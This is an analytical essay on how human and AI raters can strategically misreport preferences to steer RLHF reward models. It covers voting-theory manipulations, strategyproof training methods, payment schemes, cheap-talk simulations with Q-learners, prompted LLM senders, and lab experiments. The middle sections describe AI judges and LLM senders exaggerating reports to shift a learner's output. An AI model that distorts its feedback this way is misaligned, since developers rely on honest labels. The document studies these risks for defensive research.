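The worry that raters might manipulate RLHF in this way comes largely from voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs. In elections, the Borda count gives each candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them, so voters can help their favorite by ranking a strong rival last.

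Suppose three raters compare four responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, A wins eight of its nine comparisons and B wins seven, so A gets the highest reward. If the third rater instead votes as though their order were B, C, D, A, A wins only six and B still wins seven, so B gets the highest reward even though two of the three raters prefer A to B.

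Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether annotators do this. In their example, honest users give feedback to a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 20 points to the other 20%. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons would favor the answer that omits it. Low-income users in this position have a strong reason to exaggerate.

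The same researchers propose training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects the labels. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of their method, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% when they trained on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when they trained on both. Such a model can show a developer where raters disagree, but not whether either side is misreporting.

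### How one rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study k raters who each label n fixed pairs of responses. Each rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, and the weights differ from rater to rater. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across raters.

In one example, the first rater cares only about one feature, say accuracy, and the second only about another, say warmth. Model A scores 0.5 on both features, while model B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A learner that estimates both raters' weights and maximizes their total reward picks A if both are honest. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, the learner picks B. The first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes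 the reward of the worst-off rater.

A second example shows how much damage one rater can do. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain product, with a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Bullet points | True total reward | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
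| Model B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Nobody cares about bullet points, but the eleventh rater claims to care only about them, so the learner switches to B. The switch destroys 99% of the total reward and gains the eleventh rater 0.01.

The attack works because one rater can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could block it by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size, but this would ignore real differences in how much raters care. Rescaling would not stop the first rater in the accuracy-and-warmth example, whose lie would still make B win by 0.53 to 0.50.

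### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that any strategyproof training method with k raters can lose a fraction (k − 1)/k of the achievable reward in the worst case. For ten raters, that is 90%, however many labels the developer collects.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes something the model could do, and each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule without randomness that has at least three possible winners can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's first choice always wins.

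Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator, and the other nine rank the dictator's first choice last and the dictator's second choice first. The first choice is worth 1 in total to the ten raters and the second almost 10, so the dictatorship gets only about a tenth of what is possible. A rule that allows only two outcomes avoids dictatorship, but it does badly when every rater prefers an outcome it excludes.

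Picking the dictator by lottery doesn't improve the worst case. If the raters all have different first choices but share a second choice, the lottery always picks a first choice worth 1 in total, never the shared second choice worth almost 10.

### The pessimistic median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model's average features can take any combination of values within their ranges, so raising one never requires lowering another. The best model then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the median acts as a majority vote on each feature, and no rater can gain by voting against their own wishes.

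This assumption fails when the developer must choose between a brief model and a warm one. Developers of real language models face many such tradeoffs, for example between thoroughness and brevity.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the true weights.
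3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median on each feature.
4. Choose the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

If the learner knew the weights exactly, this method would be strategyproof. Because the learner has to estimate them, a rater may gain a little by misreporting. The guarantee limits this gain to an amount proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater. Four times as many labels halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well each rater's pairs cover everything the model might do, because a lie could steer training towards behaviour that the pairs barely test. Raters who overstate a weight without changing its sign do no harm, because overstating only makes the learner more certain of the sign.

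The guaranteed bound on the loss in average reward has two parts. With k raters who each supply n labels, the first part is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as raters are added, while the second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows unless each rater supplies more labels. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many raters, the developer would need a hundred times as many labels from each. The method may need fewer labels in practice than the guarantee implies.

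The first part relies on the median weight approaching the average as raters are added. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. The theorem doesn't include symmetry as a condition. In the Pell Grant example, the median weight stays at −1 and the average at 3.2 no matter how many users give feedback. The method would then leave out the information, as the Borda count does.

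### Votes that carry no strength

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable result for ordinary pooled training. They also assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of features, but they suppose that raters always vote for the response they prefer, so a label shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. They prove that pooled training then approaches a strategyproof rule.

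In their model, the deployed system faces the same kinds of pairs as the raters did and chooses between responses at random, with probabilities set by its scores. Its effect on each person's welfare is the same as if it picked a rater at random for every pair and followed that rater's vote. If six of ten raters vote for A, this rule picks A 60% of the time. A rater's vote on a pair only makes their chosen response more likely for that pair, so voting for the response they like less can never help them.

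This seems to conflict with the finding of Kleine Buening and colleagues that existing methods are open to manipulation, but the two papers define honesty differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues count choices as honest only if they include the Bradley–Terry noise, so a rater who should pick a response 69% of the time misreports by picking it every time. With ten raters, this raises the response's chance of being picked under the random-rater rule by about 3 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that pooled training is open to this manipulation too. When choices are noisy, a rater always gains by acting as though their preferences were stronger. Without noise, an honest rater already votes the same way every time, so they can't exaggerate any further.

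The difference shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, so it matters mainly for close comparisons. Always voting for the response one prefers is also a mild form of manipulation, and many people would call it honest.

In the Borda example, the third rater does something worse, voting for C and D over A while preferring A to both. The lie helps the rater because the learner uses all the votes to pick one winner from four responses. If the system instead chose between A and C, or A and D, as often as the raters compared them, the lie would make it choose the response the rater likes less. Whether pooled training is strategyproof therefore depends partly on how the developer uses the scores. A chatbot tuned strongly towards the highest-scoring answer is closer to the Borda case.

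Wojtowicz and colleagues agree that strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Following a randomly chosen rater can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, for instance when a few people strongly want something that most people mildly oppose. They found only limited losses in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The last dataset had 2,387 annotators, some of whom were worse off under the random-rater rule than under a coin flip between responses.

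### Paying raters and weighting their labels

A developer could also pay raters in a way that makes lying unprofitable. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person in effect pays for the harm their report does to others. Suppose nine raters together value model A at $30 more than model B, and a tenth values B at $20 more than A. If all are honest, the developer deploys A. The tenth rater could get B by claiming to value it at $40 more, but would then owe $30 for something worth $20 to them. If the tenth rater really valued B at $50 more, they would willingly pay the $30, and B would be the better choice for the group.

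*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) adapts the VCG mechanism to people who can compare options but can't put a price on them. The paper applies it to an electricity grid that pays households to shift their power use. The planner estimates each household's costs from K pairwise choices and uses the estimates to calculate payments. The most a household can gain by misreporting then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

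The planner must know which features determine costs and how noisy each household's choices are. Otherwise it cannot tell a household with high costs from one that answers consistently. A developer using VCG would also need raters who can put a monetary value on a chatbot's behaviour. The mechanism reveals what raters want, so it would not help a developer who wants their unbiased judgment of quality.

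Peer prediction pays raters according to how well their labels predict other raters' labels, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are correct. Suppose raters call 80% of responses good, and a rater who thinks a response is bad expects a colleague to agree 40% of the time. A flat payment for agreement would lead this rater to say "good", which matches 60% of the time. The developer can remove this incentive to mislabel by paying more for matches on rare labels, say $5 for "bad" and $1.25 for "good". Saying "bad" is then worth $2 on average, and "good" $0.75. A rater who thinks the response is good expects agreement 85% of the time, so "good" is worth $1.06 on average and "bad" $0.75.

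To set these payments, the developer must know how common each label would be if everyone were honest. Raters could earn $5 every time by all agreeing to say "bad". The scheme also rewards raters who share a bias, because their biased labels predict one another well.

Another option is to give more weight to raters who have been accurate. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, raters state the probability that one response is better, and the platform later checks which one was. It then multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × (squared error), where α is a small constant. Raters minimize their expected squared error by reporting what they believe. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.28 if they report 0.8.

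Small changes to the formula can give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8. The paper also shows that a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error rewards exaggeration, and that methods that estimate the truth from the labels themselves reward siding with the majority. Taking the median keeps raters honest but never comes to rely on the best one.

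Like the recalibrating learner, the platform needs to find out the truth afterwards, which it can do for traffic reports by checking road sensors. The proof also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake, not to steer the model later.

### What raters with opposed interests can reveal together

If the learner can account for raters' biases when interpreting their labels, several raters can reveal more than a single biased rater can. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, with the second hearing what the first says. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but the second never helps if they are biased in the same direction, because a second expert who also wants a high reward will confirm the first one's exaggeration. Even with opposing biases, one statement from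 each expert can't reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may.

Raters usually work separately, which makes full revelation easier in theory. Suppose two raters have biases of 0.25 and −0.25, so that neither could convey anything alone if the learner knew their bias. They report at the same time, and the learner follows these rules:

- If the reports agree, it believes them.
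- If the upward-biased rater gives the lower report, it picks a reward between the two.
- If the upward-biased rater gives the higher report, it assigns a reward of 1 when the lower report is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

For a response worth 0.4, the upward-biased rater wants a score of 0.65. An honest report gives 0.4, which is 0.25 away from that target. Any exaggeration gives 1, which is 0.35 away. The downward-biased rater wants 0.15, and understating the quality would also give 1. Neither rater gains by lying, so the learner finds out the exact quality.

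Crawford and Sobel's receiver would carry out this threat only if a disagreement convinced it that the response was perfect or worthless, and that belief is hard to justify. A learner with a fixed rule can carry out the threat without holding that belief. But the scheme requires both raters to see exactly the same quality. If they made even small errors of judgment, their honest reports would often differ in the direction that triggers an extreme reward.

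A less fragile approach is possible when responses have several qualities. *Learning from Experts* (2008) reports that Marco Battaglini proved in 2002 that the number of dimensions matters for what several experts can reveal, and that full revelation is possible under certain conditions. His method relies on each expert only in a direction where that expert has nothing to gain. Suppose one rater wants responses to seem warmer than they are but has no stake in accuracy, and another has a stake in accuracy but not in warmth. The developer can ask the first only about accuracy and the second only about warmth, and both can answer honestly however large their biases are.

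Several senders can still inform a receiver when their judgment is imperfect. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) cites work by Ambrus and Lu in which senders observe the state imperfectly but can still come arbitrarily close to revealing it, if the range of possible states is large enough.

Dividing the questions this way requires the developer to know each rater's bias and to record who gave each label, which pooled training does not do. It also requires each rater to be competent on the questions where they have no stake. That may be hard to arrange for financial advice, because the people best able to judge its accuracy are often those whose business it threatens.

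## Computer experiments: reinforcement learners and language models as biased senders

Developers now get many preference labels from language models, so the rater in the Crawford–Sobel game can be a language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a biased or overconfident AI evaluator can distort the trained model's objective. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts any gap between an AI judge's preferences and human preferences as bias, including gaps caused by error. An AI judge is biased in Crawford and Sobel's sense only if its training or instructions give it an incentive to favor a different reward than the receiver would choose. Several researchers have built senders with such an incentive and measured how much they reveal.

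### A sender that learns from its payoffs

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, gave the sender's role to a Q-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error. In their simulations, the state takes one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the sender has 21 messages. The algorithm stores an estimated payoff for every pair of state and message. After each round, it moves the estimate for the pair it just used 5% of the way towards the payoff it received. For example, an estimate of −0.0200 becomes −0.0195 after a payoff of −0.0100. The algorithm usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state, but it sometimes tries another at random.

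The receiver knows the sending algorithm's current strategy, including how often it experiments, and responds to each message with the average state given that message. The receiver doesn't try to train the algorithm.

When the sender and receiver have the same preferences, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the receiver chooses 0.5 after every message, and the algorithm happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.8 than in other states. The receiver's response to that message rises a little above 0.5. The message now earns a slightly higher reward than the others in high states and a slightly lower one in low states, so the algorithm shifts its use from low states to high ones, which raises the response further.

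Calvano and colleagues proved that, if experimentation is rare enough in the long run, any strategy the algorithm settles on has three properties: states that share a message are adjacent, the middle state has its own messages, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative strategy with these properties has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side, moving outward from the middle state. It reduces the variance from 0.0917 before any message to 0.0018 within the groups, so its explained share is 98%. This minimum share approaches 100% as the grid becomes finer.

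The explained share ended between 98.0% and 99.5% in simulations that started from babbling, and between 98.5% and 99.7% in those that started from full honesty. In the honest-start simulations, the algorithm therefore stopped revealing some of the information it had revealed at first.

Experimentation causes this loss. Suppose the sender is honest 90% of the time and sends a random message otherwise. The receiver allows for the random messages by moving each response a tenth of the way towards 0.5, so it responds to the message for state 0.10 with 0.14 and to the message for 0.05 with 0.095. Both sides want the action 0.10 when the state is 0.10, but the sender gets closer to it by sending the message for 0.05. The algorithm experiments heavily at first, learns to exaggerate in this way, and can remain stuck with groups at both ends of the scale after it has almost stopped experimenting.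 When Calvano and colleagues reduced experimentation very slowly, the algorithm nearly always escaped and reached full honesty.

### Why a biased sender's messages cycle

The algorithm never settles when the sender is biased. Calvano and colleagues proved that no Crawford–Sobel equilibrium is a stable outcome of learning if the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 on their grid).

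Unused messages are one reason. At b = 0.1, the finest partition in the continuous game has two intervals, with actions 0.15 and 0.65. If the sender uses one message for each interval, the remaining messages appear only when the algorithm experiments. Experiments are equally likely in every state, so the receiver responds to these messages with about 0.5. The best action for a sender in state 0.40 is 0.5, but the equilibrium gives it 0.65. The algorithm learns that an unused message earns a higher reward in this state, and the equilibrium breaks down. Using several messages for each interval doesn't prevent this, because small chance differences in how the algorithm uses them grow.

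In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm's strategy divided at a threshold state. States above the threshold formed one or more stable groups, and the states within each group shared messages. Senders in the top group want a higher action than they get, but no other message leads to one.

Below the threshold, the messages came close to revealing each state, but their meanings kept changing. With b = 0.1, a sender in state 0.20 wants the action 0.30, so it gains by copying the message for a higher state. The sender does the same in other low states, until the message once used for the lowest state is no longer sent regularly. The receiver then responds to that message with about 0.5, and the sender starts using it in states near the middle, which separates them from the lower states where it had copied their old message. Eventually the sender uses the new message in the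 lower states too. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator".

The sender and the receiver both did better on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The sender's expected loss is the residual variance plus b², as in that equilibrium, so more precise messages help both. A company that knew the best equilibrium would still earn more by letting the algorithm choose its messages.

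When the sender was biased, however, it eventually did worse the more gradually the algorithm reduced its experimentation. A designer who isn't sure whether the sender is biased therefore faces a tradeoff, since slow learning leads to full honesty when interests are aligned and to a poor cycle when they are not.

The good results also depend on a receiver that keeps up with changes in what the messages mean. A message that means 0.05 at one point in the cycle may mean 0.40 later, and a reward model fitted to labels from the whole period would average the two. Calvano and colleagues extended their proofs to a receiver that has to learn what the messages mean, but only if it learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information because the sender would keep adjusting to outdated responses, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

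If a developer retrains a reward model less often than its raters change their habits, the reward model is a slow receiver. This happens in the exaggeration race described earlier, where raters adapt fully to each correction before the developer makes the next one.

### When both sides learn by trial and error

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, used similar algorithms for both the sender and the receiver. The receiver learns from its payoffs how to respond to each message, without access to the sender's strategy. Their main version has six states (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2), six messages and eleven possible actions. They ran 1,000 simulations of up to ten million rounds at each level of bias.

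With so few states, the theoretical limits differ from those of the continuous game. Honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, half the distance between states, and babbling is the only equilibrium above 0.3. At a bias of 0.3, a sender in state 0 is indifferent between revealing the state, which leads to the action 0, and claiming to be in one of the other five, which leads to their average, 0.6.

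The algorithms nearly always reached an equilibrium, and the sender revealed less as its bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They switched to the less informative one at biases where the sender was almost indifferent between the two. At biases below 0.1, the sender often revealed less than it could have in the most informative equilibrium. It was fully honest only when its bias was close to zero, and by a bias of about 0.05 the algorithms had already moved to the equilibrium that is the most informative one possible just above 0.1.

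The number of available messages affected the outcome only when it was too small. With nine messages instead of six, the sender learned to avoid the extra ones. With three, the sender and receiver tended to reach the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. This suggests that adding points to a rating scale that already has enough would not get more information from a biased rater.

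When low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the sender, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation. A receiver that responded optimally could never do worse than by ignoring the sender, so learning from payoffs doesn't always protect a learner from manipulation.

Unused messages are probably why Calvano and colleagues' algorithm cycles while Condorelli and Furlan's settles. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the sender never stops experimenting, so the receiver always has a reason to respond to an unused message with about 0.5, which attracts senders near the middle. Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation fade to zero, so the receiver's response to an unused message stays wherever learning left it, usually at an action that no sender wants. In their simulations, longer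 experimentation instead brought the two sides closer to the most informative equilibrium.

### Language models told to want a higher number

A language model already knows a language before the game starts, and its developers have usually trained it to be honest. *Truthful AI Advisors* collected 39,569 messages from eight such models. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and a payoff formula, and asked for one short message to a receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third emphasized honesty. Every combination of model, bias and prompt version used the same 200 states.

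In place of a receiver, the researchers fitted a decoder, a statistical procedure that predicts the state from the sender's messages, and treated its prediction as the receiver's action. The decoder is thus a recalibrating learner with access to the true states.

They measured information by dividing the scale into 20 equal ranges and calculating how much the messages narrowed down which range contained the state. A score of 1 means the messages identify the range, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it. This measure is stricter than the explained share because being nearly right does not raise the score. At b = 0.01, the most informative equilibrium has an explained share of 96% but scores only 0.53.

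| Bias, b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information score in that equilibrium | Sender's loss in that equilibrium | Sender's loss if the receiver learns the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The first four models the researchers tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 0.78 and 0.94, which is 1.8 to 4.2 times the equilibrium values. Their scores fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. Telling the models to maximize their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

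The later models, which reason at length before answering, didn't use the equilibrium partition unprompted either. The models generally reported the true state plus the bias, b. For example, with a bias of 0.08 and a state of 0.40, such a model sends 0.48. A receiver that has seen enough of these messages can subtract 0.08 and recover the state.

This pattern is compatible with clumsy honesty, but it is also a good strategy. The prompts didn't tell the models how the receiver would interpret a message. Adding b is the best reply to a learner that takes messages at face value, and it does as well as honesty against one that recalibrates. A model that had worked this out would send the same messages as one that simply reported the number that scored highest in its payoff formula.

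An AI judge that inflated every score equally would do little harm in pairwise comparisons, where a shared bias cancels.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The researchers then told all eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. In a control condition, they gave a number that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. They counted how often a message stated the equilibrium interval containing the state.

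| Model | Correct interval when told the right number | Correct interval when told the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four earlier models | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the four positive biases. The reasoning models all produced the equilibrium at least some of the time, sometimes very precisely. At b = 0.04, the equilibrium boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the researchers estimated GPT-5.5's upper two at 0.1803 and 0.5118. They could not test for the lowest boundary because only about two of the 200 states lay below it.

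The wrong number of intervals was meant to test whether a model calculates the partition or just uses the number it is given. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that sometimes ignored the number and gave the true equilibrium. GPT-5.5 instead sent only labels, such as "Interval 9". When the number was right, GPT-5.5 might have calculated the boundaries or reproduced a formula that works for any number. The formula is standard and was very likely in the models' training data, so even Gemini's success doesn't show that it derived the equilibrium from the payoffs.

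Knowing the number of intervals raised the sender's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, and reduced the information conveyed in 30. The reason is that the decoder adapts to whatever the sender does, which makes full disclosure better for the sender than the equilibrium partition. At b = 0.01, a sender who uses the partition loses about 34 times as much as one whose messages reveal the state (last two columns of the earlier table).

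When asked outside the game which action each side would like best, the reasoning models answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to use the partition unprompted. The earlier models did worse, with 39 of 60 correct, largely because Llama-3.3-70B was right only 7% of the time. Llama also broke the message format so often that the researchers treated its results as a failure, not as evidence about strategy.

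Vagueness never gave the models an advantage in this experiment, so the results can't show whether they would be vague if it did. The researchers say they would test this next.

### How a faulty decoder misread the messages

The researchers' first analysis gave different results about which models could produce the equilibrium. They had designed its decoder in advance for messages like "0.48". If a message contained a number, the decoder predicted the state from that number. Otherwise, it used a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

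When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, some began to send intervals and labels, which this decoder misread. For example, a program that takes the last number in a message would read both "interval 1 of 4" and "interval 3 of 4" as 4, so the sender would appear to reveal nothing. Because of the error, the researchers missed the split between reasoning models and the rest, and classified the models in a way they later withdrew as false.

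The planned test of the decoder did not reveal the problem because it used messages sent at zero bias, which were nearly all plain numbers, and the decoder handles those well. The researchers found the error by checking in the raw text whether each message stated a correct interval and whether the state lay inside it. They then built a decoder that could read intervals, and its results agreed with the check of the raw text.

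Two related mistakes show how much the results can depend on how the messages are read. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings couldn't recover the size of a number from its digits, so it made nearly complete disclosure look like babbling. The procedure for counting intervals added a penalty of 5.3 for each extra interval, when the total squared variation to be explained was only about 17, so it reported two intervals for a perfect sender with seven.

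A reward model can misread its raters in the same way. The rater with a bias of 0.05 described earlier might use only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, giving a 3 to the worst 13% of responses. A learner calibrated on raters who use the whole scale would treat this 3 as a middling score and give poor responses middling rewards. The developer might also conclude that the rater's labels are uninformative, when they distinguish three levels of quality. Comparing this rater's raw labels with responses of known quality would reveal the mistake, but testing the learner on labels from other raters would not.

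### Why these senders are poor stand-ins for people

The prompt assigned the language models a stake in the decoder's prediction, but they did not actually gain from a high prediction or lose from a low one. A financial adviser who labels answers about pensions may lose clients to the finished system, and a payoff formula in a prompt does not create a comparable motive. The models reported the same way whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty, perhaps because they did not treat the payoff as theirs, or because reporting the truth plus b satisfied both instructions equally well.

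Q-learning algorithms respond only to their payoffs, so nothing else discourages them from lying or inclines them to use words in their ordinary sense. They also need far more practice than a rater gets. These simulations run for millions of rounds, while a contractor might submit a few thousand labels.

To make their model more lifelike, Calvano and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from a message's natural meaning, or made some receivers take messages literally. The same patterns of learning appeared, and the algorithm came to use the messages in their natural sense. However, a small penalty is much weaker than the reluctance of a person who would rather not lie at all. Condorelli and Furlan point out that simple reinforcement learners fit the laboratory evidence badly, because human senders tend to reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

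## Laboratory experiments with paid human senders

Since the 1990s, economists have paid people to play versions of the Crawford–Sobel game. They have usually found overcommunication, meaning that senders reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

### Cai and Wang's game

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran the best-known of these experiments and published the final version in 2006. In each round, a computer drew a state of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability and showed it to the sender. The sender then sent a message such as "The number I received is 5". Senders could also name several numbers, and the computer then sent one of them at random. The receiver chose an action from 1 to 9, and both players earned points:

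receiver's payoff = 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

sender's payoff = 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

Here s is the state, a is the action and d is the sender's bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Both players knew the bias. If each state stands for a fifth of the scale, dividing d by 10 converts it to the units of the earlier sections, giving 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.40. Babbling is the only equilibrium when d exceeds 2.5, which matches the earlier threshold of 1/4.

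The participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, in sessions of 28 or 32 people. No two people met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a liar. The computer reassigned roles each round, so people played as both sender and receiver. Their screens showed the payoffs for every action in every state. After each round, both players saw the true state, the message, the action and the payoffs.

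The next table compares the correlations Cai and Wang observed with those predicted for the most informative equilibrium. The predictions for messages assume that a sender who groups several states together names one of them at random.

| Bias, d | Groups of states in equilibrium | State and message: predicted | State and message: observed | State and action: predicted | State and action: observed |
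|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each state separate | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 1.2 | 1–3 and 5–9 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 1 and 3–9 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| 4 | All together | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

All the observed correlations fell as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. At the three larger biases, the messages correlated with the truth more strongly than in equilibrium, but the receivers' actions did so only at the largest bias. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the actions correlated with the truth slightly less than predicted, so the receivers did not benefit from the senders' extra honesty.

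### What senders revealed when theory predicts silence

The largest bias gives the clearest test because messages carry no information in any equilibrium at that bias. Cai and Wang recorded 580 rounds there.

| Message | Times sent | Average true state | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

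Senders chose the top message in 57% of rounds, but the other messages were strong evidence of a low state. By the measure used in earlier sections, the explained share is about 19%, compared with 0% in equilibrium.

Senders who sent a 5 had, on average, seen a slightly lower state than those who sent a 3. Of the 80 senders who sent a 5, 35 had seen a 1, which suggests that they had added the bias of 4 to the state they saw. A learner designed to treat higher labels as always meaning better responses would misinterpret such messages.

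The receivers mostly trusted the messages too much. After every message except 1, their average action was above the average true state. Although the messages contained useful information, the receivers earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5.

Cai and Wang also calculated what receivers would have earned from different ways of reading the messages in the longest session at this bias, which had 496 rounds.

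| How the receiver reads messages | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Believes every message | 58.2 |
| As the actual receivers did | 65.7 |
| Ignores every message and chooses 5 | 71.6 |
| Assumes that every sender added the bias | 71.9 |
| Responds as well as possible to what each message meant | 76.6 |

The first row shows a face-value learner, which does worse than a learner that ignores the messages, as in the earlier calculations for a large bias. The last row shows a recalibrating learner that has finished learning. Overcommunication therefore helps a developer who can find out what each label means.

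#### No sign of learning

In the 496-round session, overcommunication did not fade with practice, which suggests it was not a beginner's mistake. The 32 participants played 31 rounds each at the bias of 4. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds, 0.47 in rounds 16 to 20 and 0.34 in the last six. Payoffs showed no trend either.

Cai and Wang accept that people might need longer to learn. They point to an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues in which senders came to reveal less and receivers became less gullible. Blume's participants played 60 rounds, met each opponent about ten times and saw a summary of how other pairs had played. Cai and Wang's participants saw only their own games.

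#### Replications

Two variations left Cai and Wang's result almost unchanged. In one, they made payoffs less sensitive to mistakes and let senders use vague messages such as "1 or 3". In the other, the sender's information was sometimes wrong. Receivers still relied on the messages, so they probably weren't just deferring to an all-knowing expert.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same result with 118 students in Taiwan who played a similar five-state game. At the bias where only babbling is an equilibrium, the correlation between state and message was 0.39, the same as in Los Angeles. Receivers again earned slightly less than they would have by ignoring the messages. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, list nine studies of strategic communication from 1999 to 2013 that found overcommunication. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey how the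 experiments and the theory have influenced each other.

### Why payoffs stayed near the prediction

The departures from equilibrium in Cai and Wang's experiment could not be seen in average payoffs. At a bias of 4, senders earned 7.4 points more than predicted and receivers earned 5.8 points less, so the average over both roles was 51.4, close to the predicted 50.5.

The reason is that different kinds of people met at random. Suppose the state is 1, so the receiver's best action is 1 and the sender's is 5. If the sender adds 4 and the receiver believes the message, the action is 5, which gives the sender 110 points and the receiver 40. If the receiver instead subtracts 4 from that message, or if an honest sender meets a believer, the action is 1, and the sender gets 40 points and the receiver 110. The total is 150 in each case, as it is under babbling, where the receiver chooses 5. In other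 states the totals differ, but the gains and losses still roughly cancelled across the whole session.

A developer can't judge from average results alone how strategic a group of raters is. Cai and Wang found the departures from equilibrium only by comparing each message with the true state.

### Explanation one: people reason only a few steps ahead
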